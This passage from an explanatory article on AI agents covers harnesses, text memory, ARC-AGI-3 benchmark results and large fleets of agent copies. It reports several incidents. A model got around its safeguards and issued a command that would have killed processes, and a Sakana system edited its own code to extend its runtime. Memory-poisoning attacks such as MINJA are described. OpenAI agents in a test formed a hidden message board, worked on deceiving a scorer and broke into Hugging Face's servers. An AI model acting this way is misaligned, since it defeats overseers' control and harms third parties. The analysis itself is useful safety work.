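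Both instructions were text that the model was given or found while working. It was answering prompts throughout, but it followed the contest organisers' sentence instead of OpenAI's. The weights mattered too, since the earlier models were less persistent.

OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other entrants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it. One came from Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest, so OpenAI's model had in effect written part of the prompt for a competitor's model.

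After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It had also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained the new model to remember them better. It added a monitor that examines the entire run instead of one action at a time, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to an outcome that nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user. OpenAI also gave users better tools for inspecting what the model has done.

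OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company rated all the ones they missed as low severity. It gave no figures, and a replay doesn't always reproduce the original behaviour. One of the missed actions was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out before it took effect, so the low rating partly reflects luck. OpenAI restored limited internal access, and after several weeks it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

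### How notes give continuity to a fixed model

The inbox assistant's weights are the same at 3 p.m. as at 9 a.m., and its notes connect the two runs. OpenClaw similarly stores its memory as ordinary text files, and its memory guide states that "there is no hidden state". The harness loads one file of long-term facts and decisions at the start of each session. Daily notes contain more detail. The harness loads today's and yesterday's notes when the user begins a new session, and the agent can search the older ones.

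Moving information between these files takes further calls. Before the harness shortens a long conversation, it runs a silent turn that reminds the agent to save anything important. A scheduled process called "dreaming" later scores recent material and moves what qualifies into the long-term file. If that file gets too long, the harness keeps all of it on disk but copies only part into the context, so the agent can behave as if it had forgotten something that is still in its files.

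Text has a big advantage over weights as a form of memory, which is that the owner can open the file, find a mistake and delete it. Until someone does, though, the mistake comes back every time the harness loads the note. Suppose the inbox assistant wrongly records that a client has agreed to pay double for urgent work. In a chat without memory, the error would end with the conversation. The inbox assistant reads the note 336 times a week. If the chance that it acts on a note at any one reading is $q$, the chance that it does so at least once in $n$ readings is

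$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

With $q$ at 1 per cent and $n$ at 336, this comes to about 97 per cent. The formula assumes that the readings are independent, which isn't quite right, because the same model tends to treat the same note in the same way. It may act on the error at once, or not for months, until a relevant email arrives.

An attacker can exploit this by planting a note. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes a document that an agent finds in a routine web search, which corrupts the agent's long-term memory and affects an unrelated session weeks later. Chu presents this as something that has happened in real use but cites no case, so it is better to treat it as a possibility. Chu gives firmer evidence that planting a note can work in a report on an attack called MINJA, in which the attacker only sends the agent ordinary-looking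 queries and gets a false record into its memory 98.2 per cent of the time. That figure does not measure how often the record causes harm.

Researchers differ on how much access an attacker needs to poison an agent's memory. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, class memory poisoning among attacks that require access to the agent's internal components, which they consider severe but less practical. MINJA suggests that for some agents, sending queries is enough. It's hard to know how common such agents are, partly because none of the benchmarks in Chu's survey tests attacks that develop across sessions.

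OpenClaw tries to limit the problem by recording where information came from and keeping untrusted material out of the process that updates the long-term file. As described, this filter doesn't cover the daily notes, which the agent can also read. The guide also warns that a note about permissions "does not enforce policy". If the translator's assistant has a note saying "Never accept more than 2,000 words a day", the note is only text in the prompt. A harness rule that blocks any reply accepting more than that would work even if the model ignored the note or an attacker changed it.

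### If the weights changed during use

Today's agents mostly learn by writing text. Researchers are also working on continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after release, usually by changing its own weights. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI governance from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that this isn't yet standard because a model that learns a new task this way often gets worse at old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Current language models are therefore largely static.

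If researchers solve this problem, a safety test of the original file would gradually go out of date. In the agent formulas given earlier, the weights $\theta$ had no time index. With continual learning, they would need one:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \Delta(\theta_t, D_t)$$

Here $D_t$ is what the model encounters during use and $\Delta$ is the resulting change. A test before release examines $\theta_0$. After a thousand updates, customers would be using $\theta_{1000}$. If each customer's copy learned separately, there would be as many versions as customers. Goemans and colleagues point out that a model that was safe when tested could drift into unsafe behaviour. A malicious user might feed it harmful data, or it might accidentally lose some of its safety training while learning something else. They suggest monitoring models after release, but how well this works would depend on how companies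 implement continual learning.

A checksum of the model file would reveal a change to the weights, but not new notes in a text memory. However, an inspector can read the notes, and a change spread across billions of weights is much harder to interpret.

Continual learning would strengthen the case for assessing weights, because they would contain more of what the agent had learned and an assessor could learn more by examining them. It would also weaken the case, because the weights would keep changing and the assessor would have to keep re-examining them.

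### The four claims in the four configurations

Kim and colleagues rate agents on seven scales, some of which closely match the four claims in "it only answers prompts". The memory scale runs from none, through memory within a session, to memory across sessions, which is a graded version of (c). The action scale runs from text only, through looking things up, to changing the environment, which is close to (d). None of the seven measures what starts a run, so they don't distinguish a coding agent that waits for a request from one that a timer starts at night.

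The wholesaler's four uses of the same weights compare as follows:

| Configuration | (a) The model computes only when something calls it | (b) A person starts every call | (c) Nothing carries over between calls | (d) The output has no effect until a person acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File on a disk | True | No calls take place | No calls take place | There is no output |
| Chat product | True | True | True only between separate conversations, and only without a memory feature | True |
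| Scheduled agent | True | False: a timer and tool results start calls | False: notes last from night to night | False for orders up to 500 euros, true for larger ones |
| Fleet of agents | True | False: other agents can start calls too | False: the agents share a memory store | False for anything the permissions allow |

### What still limits these systems

Permissions are the most direct limit, because they apply whatever the prompt contains. In OpenClaw, an extension can block a tool request before it runs, and an action can wait for the owner's approval. The harness pauses the agent's time limit during the wait, so a slow answer doesn't end the task. OpenAI's experience shows that a permission only works if the software can enforce it against an hour of determined attempts to get around it.

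Budgets limit how long an agent can run or how many passes it can make through the loop. OpenClaw by default allows 48 hours for each attempt by a model. If the attempt fails and the harness switches to a backup model, the backup gets a new 48 hours. An owner can remove the limit by setting it to zero. Hermes limits the number of passes instead. As Nous Research's *Agent loop* explains, an agent and any subagents it starts share one allowance, so the agent can't get more passes by delegating.

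These stopping rules also have to be ones the agent can't change. Redwood Research cites a Sakana AI system that edited its own code to give itself more time to run. It could do this because Sakana ran the agent's code on the same machine as the loop that controlled it. And a rule that ends one run doesn't stop the agent permanently if a timer starts another run half an hour later.

Accumulating errors limit agents in a different way, by making them less capable. If each step of a plan succeeds 99 per cent of the time and the agent never corrects a mistake, a plan of 100 steps succeeds only 37 per cent of the time. Good agents do notice and fix some of their errors, so this is a pessimistic estimate. But the same process can remove a safeguard. Suppose the inbox assistant rewrites its notes at every waking and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of dropping the line that says not to write to a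 particular client. After 30 days and 1,440 rewritings, the chance that the line is still there is

$$0.999^{1440} \approx 24\%$$

The translator can avoid this by putting the line in a file that the assistant can read but not change. OpenAI dealt with a similar problem within a single long run through extra training in remembering instructions.

People can switch these systems off. In OpenClaw, a stop command ends the whole run, including any switch to a backup model, and the owner can always shut down the computer. But somebody has to notice that something is wrong, which is harder when the agent works at night and most of its wake-ups end without a message. The owner also has to use the right control. Even with OpenClaw's heartbeat set to zero, the agent may start working again when a background command finishes.

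## How much can the surrounding software raise what one model can do?

Every test of a model is a test of a system, because weights produce no answers until software runs them. Suppose a bookkeeper wants to know how well a model adds up 300 invoices. She could ask for the total directly, tell the model to write out a running total, or give it a spreadsheet tool. She would probably get three different error rates from the same weights, and would have no good reason to call any one of them the model's true error rate.

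A developer announcing a model usually reports the best setup it has found. The published score is therefore roughly a maximum:

$$\phi_{\text{reported}}(m) \approx \max_{s \in S(m)} \phi(s)$$

Here $m$ is the model, $S(m)$ is the set of systems that people could build on it, and $\phi(s)$ is the score of system $s$. A developer has time to try only some of those systems, so someone else may later find one that scores higher.

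The set $S(m)$ should exclude systems that already contain the answers to a test, because otherwise the maximum would not measure what the model can do. For example, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs a series of AI benchmarks, released a "harness" that scores 100 per cent on every public game in its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, explains that the harness replays the moves of human players. It would therefore get the same score with any model, or with no model at all.

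For questions about risk, it also helps to limit the set to what a particular person or group could build. Goemans and colleagues note that developers increasingly ask what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time. In the same notation, with a budget $b$ and a time $t$, this is

$$\phi(m,b,t) = \max_{s \in S(m,b,t)} \phi(s)$$

A teenager with a cheap subscription and a free weekend can build far fewer systems around a model than an intelligence service can in a year. But whenever someone publishes a good harness, the teenager can get the model to do more, even though its weights haven't changed.

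### What people can add to a model

Goemans and colleagues use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that don't come from a better base model. They sort these gains by whether someone adds computing time, software or restricted assets.

Inference gain comes from spending more computation on each task when the model is in use. The model can reason for longer before answering, or make many attempts from which a program picks or combines the best. If a checker can recognise a correct answer, more attempts raise the chance of success. With a 5 per cent chance per attempt, 50 independent attempts give a 92 per cent chance of success, but if the chance per attempt is zero, more attempts don't help. Goemans and colleagues cite a technique in which a model repeatedly merges its own candidate answers into better ones. The technique brought Qwen3-4B, a small open model, level with larger reasoning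 models such as OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting. Inference gain also depends on the weights. Extra computation did little for earlier models, and became worthwhile after developers used reinforcement learning to train models to reason.

Systems gain comes from tools, prompts and harnesses. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep connects a language model to a code browser and a debugger, so it can read a program, run it and look at what went wrong. It was the first agent based on a language model to discover a zero-day, a security flaw that the software's makers don't know about. Goemans and colleagues think most products built on models add no systems gain, and only a small share extend what AI can do. They also count fine-tuning for a narrow purpose as systems gain, so some systems gain comes from changing the weights.

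Asset gain comes from something the developer and its testers don't have. For example, a government could combine a model with its own list of undisclosed software flaws or with unpublished data on pathogens. It's hard to say how much this would add, because holders of such assets seldom let outsiders test the combination.

The categories overlap. An agent that looks for security flaws needs tools to examine code, and it needs a lot of computation to examine a large amount of code. A better harness can also reduce the computation needed, as in the comparison below.

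### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games on a grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim, so the player has to find them out by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the player uses. If people typically need $h$ actions for a level and the agent needs $a$, the agent's score for that level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

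Because the ratio of human to agent actions is squared, an agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25 per cent, not 50. An unfinished level scores zero, later levels count for more, and the score for a whole game can't exceed 100 per cent.

In September 2026 the foundation tested OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, in two harnesses on games that it keeps private. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, which supplies everything needed to solve each game and lets the model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and when a conversation gets long it uses compaction, which replaces older material with a shorter version. ARC Prize's testing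 policy doesn't let models run code or search the web by default, so the two harnesses differ mostly in what information the model receives at each call.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
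| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The headline figures, 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent in the adapter, are the best results from each and come from different effort settings. The adapter added 35.9 points at maximum effort and 45.1 at high effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that even with reasoning switched off, Astra in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. The effort setting made a big difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the adapter. ARC Prize runs each test once, so the small differences between the adapter's scores could be chance.

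With the adapter, Astra also used 49 per cent fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times as fast on the combinations of game and effort setting that it solved in both harnesses.

*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) had described the likely reason in July. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8 per cent on the private games. OpenAI examined the attempts and found that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI switched on retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with a sixth of the output tokens.

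People often compare these figures in misleading ways. Sol's gain on the same games was a little under threefold. It looks nearly fivefold when Sol's 38.3 per cent is compared with its 7.8 per cent, but those scores are from different games. The Next Web admitted that its own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent in the adapter with Sol's 7.8 per cent in the Standard harness, where both the model and the harness differ.

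ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which harness is fairer. ARC Prize thinks a future general AI should be able to solve the games through the minimal interface, and it wants to compare companies on equal terms. OpenAI replies that its customers use the other settings. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet has accepted part of this argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he objects to harnesses made for the benchmark but not to general settings that every customer can use, as long as the tester reports them along with the cost. The adapter's figure is more useful for estimating risk, because someone who wants to do harm with a model has no reason to choose settings that make it perform worse.

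Changing the model also has a large effect. In March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent through the minimal interface. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The foundation had time to test it only at high effort, so the nearest comparison is with Astra's 54.8 per cent, also at high effort, although the two companies may define "high" differently. On that comparison, changing the model raised the score by about 25 points.

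The harness added 45 points to Astra at the same setting, nearly twice the model's effect, but the two effects can't simply be added or ranked because the scale stops at 100. If Opus 5 also gained 45 points from a better harness, it would reach about 75 per cent, whereas Astra at maximum effort had only 37 points left to gain. The ceiling also hides improvements. In the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level than the human baseline, but the scoring gave it hardly any credit for beating that baseline.

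The gain credited to the model also depends on whether the model or the harness is changed first. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports that Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent in the company's own harness. The company measured this itself, possibly on different games. But if Opus 5 can score that high with a good harness, replacing it with Astra would add almost nothing once the harness had been changed, compared with 25 points if the model were changed first. Dividing the gain fairly between model and harness would require testing all four combinations, on a harder test where none of them came near the maximum.

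### Several models in several harnesses

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to a full comparison in *Schema*. They tested three models, one of them at two effort settings, in three harnesses on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. They work at Impossible Research, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, not at the companies whose models they used, and they didn't retrain the models.

The basic harness came from ARC Prize and gave the model no tools. The coding harness was the one the model's developer sells to programmers, either Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and it let the model keep notes and run code. The researchers built the third harness, Schema, themselves.

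Schema has the model write down its theory of a game as a computer program. The program takes the current state and an action and predicts what the screen will show next. The harness then does four things with it:

1. It replays every move so far and lists the cases in which the program's prediction was wrong, so that the model can fix them.
2. It searches inside the program for a sequence of moves that reaches a goal chosen by the model. This uses up no moves in the real game.
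3. It carries out the plan one move at a time and compares each result with the prediction.
4. At the first mismatch it cancels the rest of the plan and returns the surprising result to the model.

In the basic harness, the four configurations scored between 1.2 and 20.2 per cent. The other results were:

| Model | Coding harness | Schema | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% | 40.7 |
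| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% | 34.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% | 40.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% | 34.4 |

Moving from the coding harness to Schema added 34 to 41 points, while moving from the weakest model to the strongest in the same harness added at most 19. Opus 4.8, the weakest of the three models in both harnesses, scored higher in Schema than either of the others did in its coding harness. The ranking also depends on the harness, since Sol at maximum effort beat Fable 5 in the coding harness but lost to it in Schema.

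Together with OpenAI's July experiment, these results give four scores for Sol on the public games: 13.3 per cent in the official harness, 38.3 with retained reasoning and compaction, 62.3 in Codex and 96.7 in Schema. Sol came out on 9 July, and the official result that month was a very poor guide to what people could do with the same model by September.

The researchers also removed parts of Schema to see what each contributed, using Opus 4.8 on the ten games that take people the most actions. The full harness scored 72.9 per cent on these games. The score fell to 52.4 per cent without the step-by-step comparison of predictions and results, to 58.8 when the model described the game in prose instead of a program, to 59.2 without the search for plans and to 62.3 without the check against past moves. In one recorded level, the agent assumed that it could use refuelling stations more than once.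 Without the step-by-step comparison, it carried on for 42 moves after the first wrong prediction, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy.

These results call for caution because Zeng and colleagues designed the harness, chose what to compare it with and ran the tests. The three models also came out within six weeks of each other, so the choice of model looks less important than it would if the study had included one from 2024. Finally, the tests used the public games. ARC Prize keeps scores on these games off its official leaderboard because it can't rule out that a designer has studied them.

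Before the benchmark's release, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tested the harnesses on the rest. The Duke harness raised Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from zero to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at zero on another. ARC Prize concluded that success with such a harness on known games doesn't carry over to unknown ones.

Schema seems to be less narrow than that. Zeng and colleagues tried it with GPT-6 Astra on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. With Schema, Astra won 19 of the 21 public games at medium effort and all 21 at maximum effort. In a basic harness, it won 11 and 19. On MazeBench, a large three-dimensional maze, Astra had collected 30 gems after 20,673 actions with Schema, compared with 23 in Codex. These gains are smaller than on ARC-AGI-3, though at maximum effort on DiG-bench there were only two more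 games to win.

A harness evidently needs more than memory and code execution to do well. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which lists outside submissions and some of the foundation's own results, has a May 2026 entry of 5.2 per cent for OpenClaw, the always-on assistant, adapted to play the games with memory and the ability to run code. In the same month, five researchers reported 38.1 per cent for DreamTeam, a system in which six agents with fixed roles share files and build a working model of the game. The two systems may have used different underlying models, so the gap can't be attributed to the harnesses alone.

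### Measuring a harness in units of training

Gains in benchmark points are hard to compare across tests, because ten points can be easy to gain on one test and very hard on another. Davidson and colleagues proposed a different measure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is how much more computation a developer would have to use in training to get the same improvement.

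Suppose $P(C)$ is the score of a plain model trained with an amount of computation $C$, and $P^{+}(C)$ is the score of that model with an enhancement such as a tool or a better prompt. The compute-equivalent gain is the number $k$ for which

$$P(kC) = P^{+}(C)$$

Suppose a benchmark score rises by ten points for every tenfold increase in training computation, and a new harness adds seven points. The harness then raises the score as much as training with about five times the computation would, so $k = 10^{0.7} \approx 5$.

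Davidson and colleagues applied this to published results on tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several answers, and better training data. Most of the enhancements were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning, where required, typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. To support their point about restricted assets, Goemans and colleagues cite the same work for a much larger figure, a factor of 1,000 for some specialised data sets.

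The method allowed the first rough comparison between a better prompt and more training compute. But the result depends on how much extra training improves performance on the task. Where it hardly helps, even a small improvement from a harness translates into an enormous compute-equivalent gain. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that the foundation's first benchmark was such a task for years, because models got much bigger without getting much better at it until they began to reason before answering. The compute-equivalent gain from reasoning on that benchmark would have been close to infinite, mainly because extra training had helped so little. A fivefold compute-equivalent gain on one test also doesn't mean that the system matches a model with five times the training compute on other tasks.

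### Does the model still set the limit?

The main objection to all this is that a harness can only bring out what the model is capable of. Goemans and colleagues discuss this objection and concede that the best-known demonstrations of systems gain, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. If harnesses generally matter only once a model is good enough, anyone worried about dangerous abilities should still watch the models.

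Much of the evidence supports the objection. Schema depends on a model that can write a program describing an unfamiliar game and correct it when it's wrong, which presumably rules out the chatbots of 2023. Repeated attempts also depend on the model, because one that never succeeds gains nothing from trying again. Goemans and colleagues themselves expect elaborate systems to help more as base models improve. Better models also seem to need less help. GPT-5.6 Sol needed Schema's full system to score 96.7 per cent, while GPT-6 Astra did at least as well when OpenAI's software only preserved its train of thought, though on different games.

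However, it is hard to tell where a model's limit is. Opus 4.6 scored zero on one of the public games with the Duke harness, and the cause could have been either the model or the harness. Schema later cleared every public game, including that one, but with newer models, so it is still unclear whether Opus 4.6 could clear it. A score shows that a model can support at least that level of performance, but a low score doesn't show that the model couldn't do better in another system. Sol's 7.8 per cent was not the model's limit, although many people could reasonably have read it that way in July.

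Goemans and colleagues give a different reply. Even if the best possible performance still depends on the best models, they say, cheap improvements raise the level that ordinary users can reach, so more people can do something dangerous. This can be put in terms of the earlier formula. If a harmful task requires a score of at least $\tau$, the number of people who could carry it out is

$$N(\tau) = \#\{\,i : \max_m \phi(m, b_i, t_i) \ge \tau\,\}$$

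where $b_i$ and $t_i$ are person $i$'s budget and time, and $m$ ranges over the models that the person can use. Suppose that a government laboratory can already reach 90 and that a task requires 60. A free harness that lifts an amateur's system from 40 to 65 leaves the highest score at 90 but adds every such amateur to $N$.

I find nothing in this reply that refutes the objection, because

 the objection is about how high the best score can go, while the reply is about how many people can reach a given score. Both can be true. The case of Qwen3-4B supports the reply, since anyone can download that model and the technique that improved it is public. Strands Agents has also published the code of its harness. What nobody has shown in these comparisons is that the gains carry over to dangerous work. Puzzle games give quick, unambiguous feedback, which suits a harness that checks predictions.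 Finding software flaws is similar in that respect, but growing a virus in a laboratory is not.

### How methods move from the harness into the weights

The line between model and harness also shifts over time. In 2022, researchers found that language models did better on hard questions when prompted to write out intermediate steps. Each step became part of the context for the next, so the model did more calculation before answering. At that stage the method was entirely outside the weights, and anyone could add it or leave it out.

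*ARC-AGI-3* describes how the technique moved from the harness into the model. Outside researchers first wrapped it around GPT-3. OpenAI developed it further in internal projects and then released o1, a model trained to reason in steps before it answers. The gain now came with the model itself, and users no longer had to ask for the steps. The paper predicts that other general ideas will also move from independent researchers to the companies' own harnesses and then into their models.

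Schiestle and Imbrie (2025), in *AI System-to-Model Innovation*, describe this as a common pattern. One of their examples is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which combined two separately trained networks, one to propose moves and one to judge positions. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, did both with a single network. They call something one model if a single training process produced all its parts, and a system otherwise. A mixture of experts is therefore one model if engineers train the experts and the component that chooses among them as a single network. Eight separately trained models with a separate program choosing among them are a system, even if a customer couldn't tell the difference.

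Moving a method into the weights doesn't necessarily make the harness less important. OpenAI says it trains its models to reason in private messages that stay in the conversation, and to continue from a summary when the conversation gets too long. The official ARC-AGI-3 harness deleted those messages, so it tested Sol under conditions OpenAI hadn't trained it for. A harness that discards reasoning can do more damage to a model trained this way than to an older model that never wrote any. It is also hard to treat the minimal harness as a measurement of the bare model, because the result reflects how well the model works with that harness.

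Models can now write some of the surrounding software. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run its own code in a sandbox (an isolated environment). For a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then others for combat and moving patrols. It also wrote one to check its predictions against what happened in the game, a function that Zeng and colleagues had built into Schema by hand. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, but people supplied only the sandbox and the loop, and Astra produced the rest. If the operator saves those programs, the next run can start with them, and the system will have improved without any change to the weights.

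## What changes when thousands of copies of one model run at once?

A company pays the large expense of training a model only once. Each further instance needs only a share of a machine's time, so starting a second one is much easier than hiring a second experienced programmer.

### Why copies are cheap

A standard approximation puts the computation for training at six operations per parameter for every token of training text. Running the finished model takes about two operations per parameter for every token. For a model with $N$ active parameters and $D$ tokens of training text, the ratio is

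$$\frac{6ND}{2N} = 3D$$

The computation used to train the model could therefore run it on three times as much text as it was trained on. Suppose a developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens over 100 days. Afterwards, the same machines could process 900 billion tokens a day. If each instance writes nonstop at the earlier figure of 4.32 million tokens a day, they could in principle run about 208,000 instances. The real number would be a lot lower, because generating text uses the hardware less efficiently than training does and agents also need computation to read, but even a tenth of that number would be over 20,000 instances.

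Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its main internal research platform runs about 30,000 agents at a time. That is about 720,000 agent-hours a day, as many hours as 90,000 people work in eight-hour shifts.

These hours are not equivalent to human hours, though. One agent may spend most of an hour waiting for a program to finish, while another writes more in that hour than a person could in a week. Several may duplicate the same work by accident. Gaugr, a company blog, reports on an Anthropic experiment that shows how hard it is to convert agent hours into human hours. Two researchers spent about a week on an open problem in AI safety and closed 23 per cent of the gap between a baseline and the best possible result. A group of Claude agents closed 97 per cent of it in 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. If the researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents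 used ten times as many hours, but nobody knows whether two people would have closed 97 per cent of the gap in ten weeks. The 800 hours also exclude the time people spent choosing the problem and writing the scoring rules.

### Sixty-four agents and one engineer

In July 2026 Jarred Sumner described how he had used agents to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner co-founded Bun and works at Anthropic. The project took 11 days and about 50 workflows, which are scripted sequences of agent tasks.

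The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes the main step, in which Sumner ran four workflows, each with its own working copy of the code and 16 Claude instances. The 64 agents translated 535,496 lines in about two days, which is at most 3,072 agent-hours, or roughly 174 lines per agent-hour. Sumner had barred the agents from running slow commands, including Rust's build tool, and none of the finished translation compiled. Fixing about 1,600 compiler errors took about 12 more hours.

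Anthropic says the agents produced a million lines in under two weeks, far more than one person could read in that time. Sumner relied on two adversarial reviews of every change and on a test suite that works in either language and has a million checks. He also spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' outputs and having Claude change the loop when something went wrong, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026).

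The job suited a large group unusually well because the old program specified what the new one should do, different agents could translate different files, and the tests could catch many of their mistakes. A research project may have none of these advantages.

### Three hundred attempts at one problem

Agents can also all try the same thing. If each of $n$ independent attempts has a chance $p$ of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-(1-p)^n$, the formula used earlier for repeated readings of a wrong note. With $p$ at 1 per cent and $n$ at 300, the chance is about 95 per cent. For any small $p$, reaching 95 per cent takes about $3/p$ attempts.

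The formula applies to accidents as well. If each of 30,000 agents has a one-in-10,000 chance of attempting something forbidden on a given day, the operator should expect about three such attempts a day, and at least one on 95 per cent of days. A tester who watched 100 agents for a day would most likely see none.

Copies of one model are not independent, however. Random sampling and different prompts make them behave somewhat differently, but they have all learned the same things and have the same gaps. Suppose a model's average success rate of 1 per cent comes from a 10 per cent chance on one problem in ten and no chance on the others. Given a problem at random, 300 attempts will then succeed about 10 per cent of the time, not 95. More generally, if $P$ is the chance per attempt and varies from problem to problem,

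$$E\left[1-(1-P)^n\right] \le 1-(1-E[P])^n$$

The simple formula, applied to an average success rate, therefore gives an upper limit for copies that work separately with the same prompts and tools.

Checking has the same weakness. If two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of bugs independently, together they miss 1 per cent. Two instances with exactly the same blind spots miss 10 per cent together. For judgements that people average, statisticians use the formula

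$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between any two judgements. With a correlation of only 0.1, a panel of 1,200 instances is worth about ten independent judges.

Sharing results can more than make up for this. Suppose a job has five steps in a row, and each of 100 agents has a 10 per cent chance of working out any given step. An agent working alone completes the job with a probability of $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000, so the chance that any of the 100 does is about 0.1 per cent. If whoever works out a step tells the others, the group needs only one success per step:

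$$\left(1-0.9^{100}\right)^5 \approx 99.99\%$$

This is too optimistic, since it again assumes independence and also assumes that every agent can recognise and use a good result. But it shows why communication between agents matters so much. Agents that share results can start from the group's best one so far instead of having to repeat one another's work.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. OpenAI investigated and published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It also let three outside researchers investigate, two from the testing organisation METR and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fuller account of what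 the agents did together.

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure hacking ability. In each task, an agent gets a program with a specified flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, so each had its own sandbox without direct internet access. But all the sandboxes got software packages from one shared service, and agents discovered they could leave messages there.

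This had begun during training. On 12 May an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own. By 4 July the agents were using the service so heavily that it broke down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted its tests on 7 July with tens of thousands of agents.

The next day, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible, noticed signs of other agents on the service and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent over 70,000 messages and files, an average of nearly 60 each.

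OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the others. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets (about 270 to 360 tasks) are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Since only 198 tasks were unsolved, either that estimate is too high or models had obtained some flags by other routes.

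Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how a flag had been obtained, so they could have submitted it and passed. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym, and their written reasoning shows that they expected such a check. Hundreds of agents spent the next few days working on ways to deceive it.

A new agent took charge of much of this work. It had the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a larger budget, and it named itself as a variant of that agent, which sent it a file of notes. The new agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Many recipients passed parts of their assignments on. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that came originally from the new agent.

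The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same effort. On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet, and it posted them on the board. Early on 11 July the same agent got Hugging Face's servers to return internal data. After a second agent repeated this and shared the result, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined in, bringing the total to about 700. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent took part.

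According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators had identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

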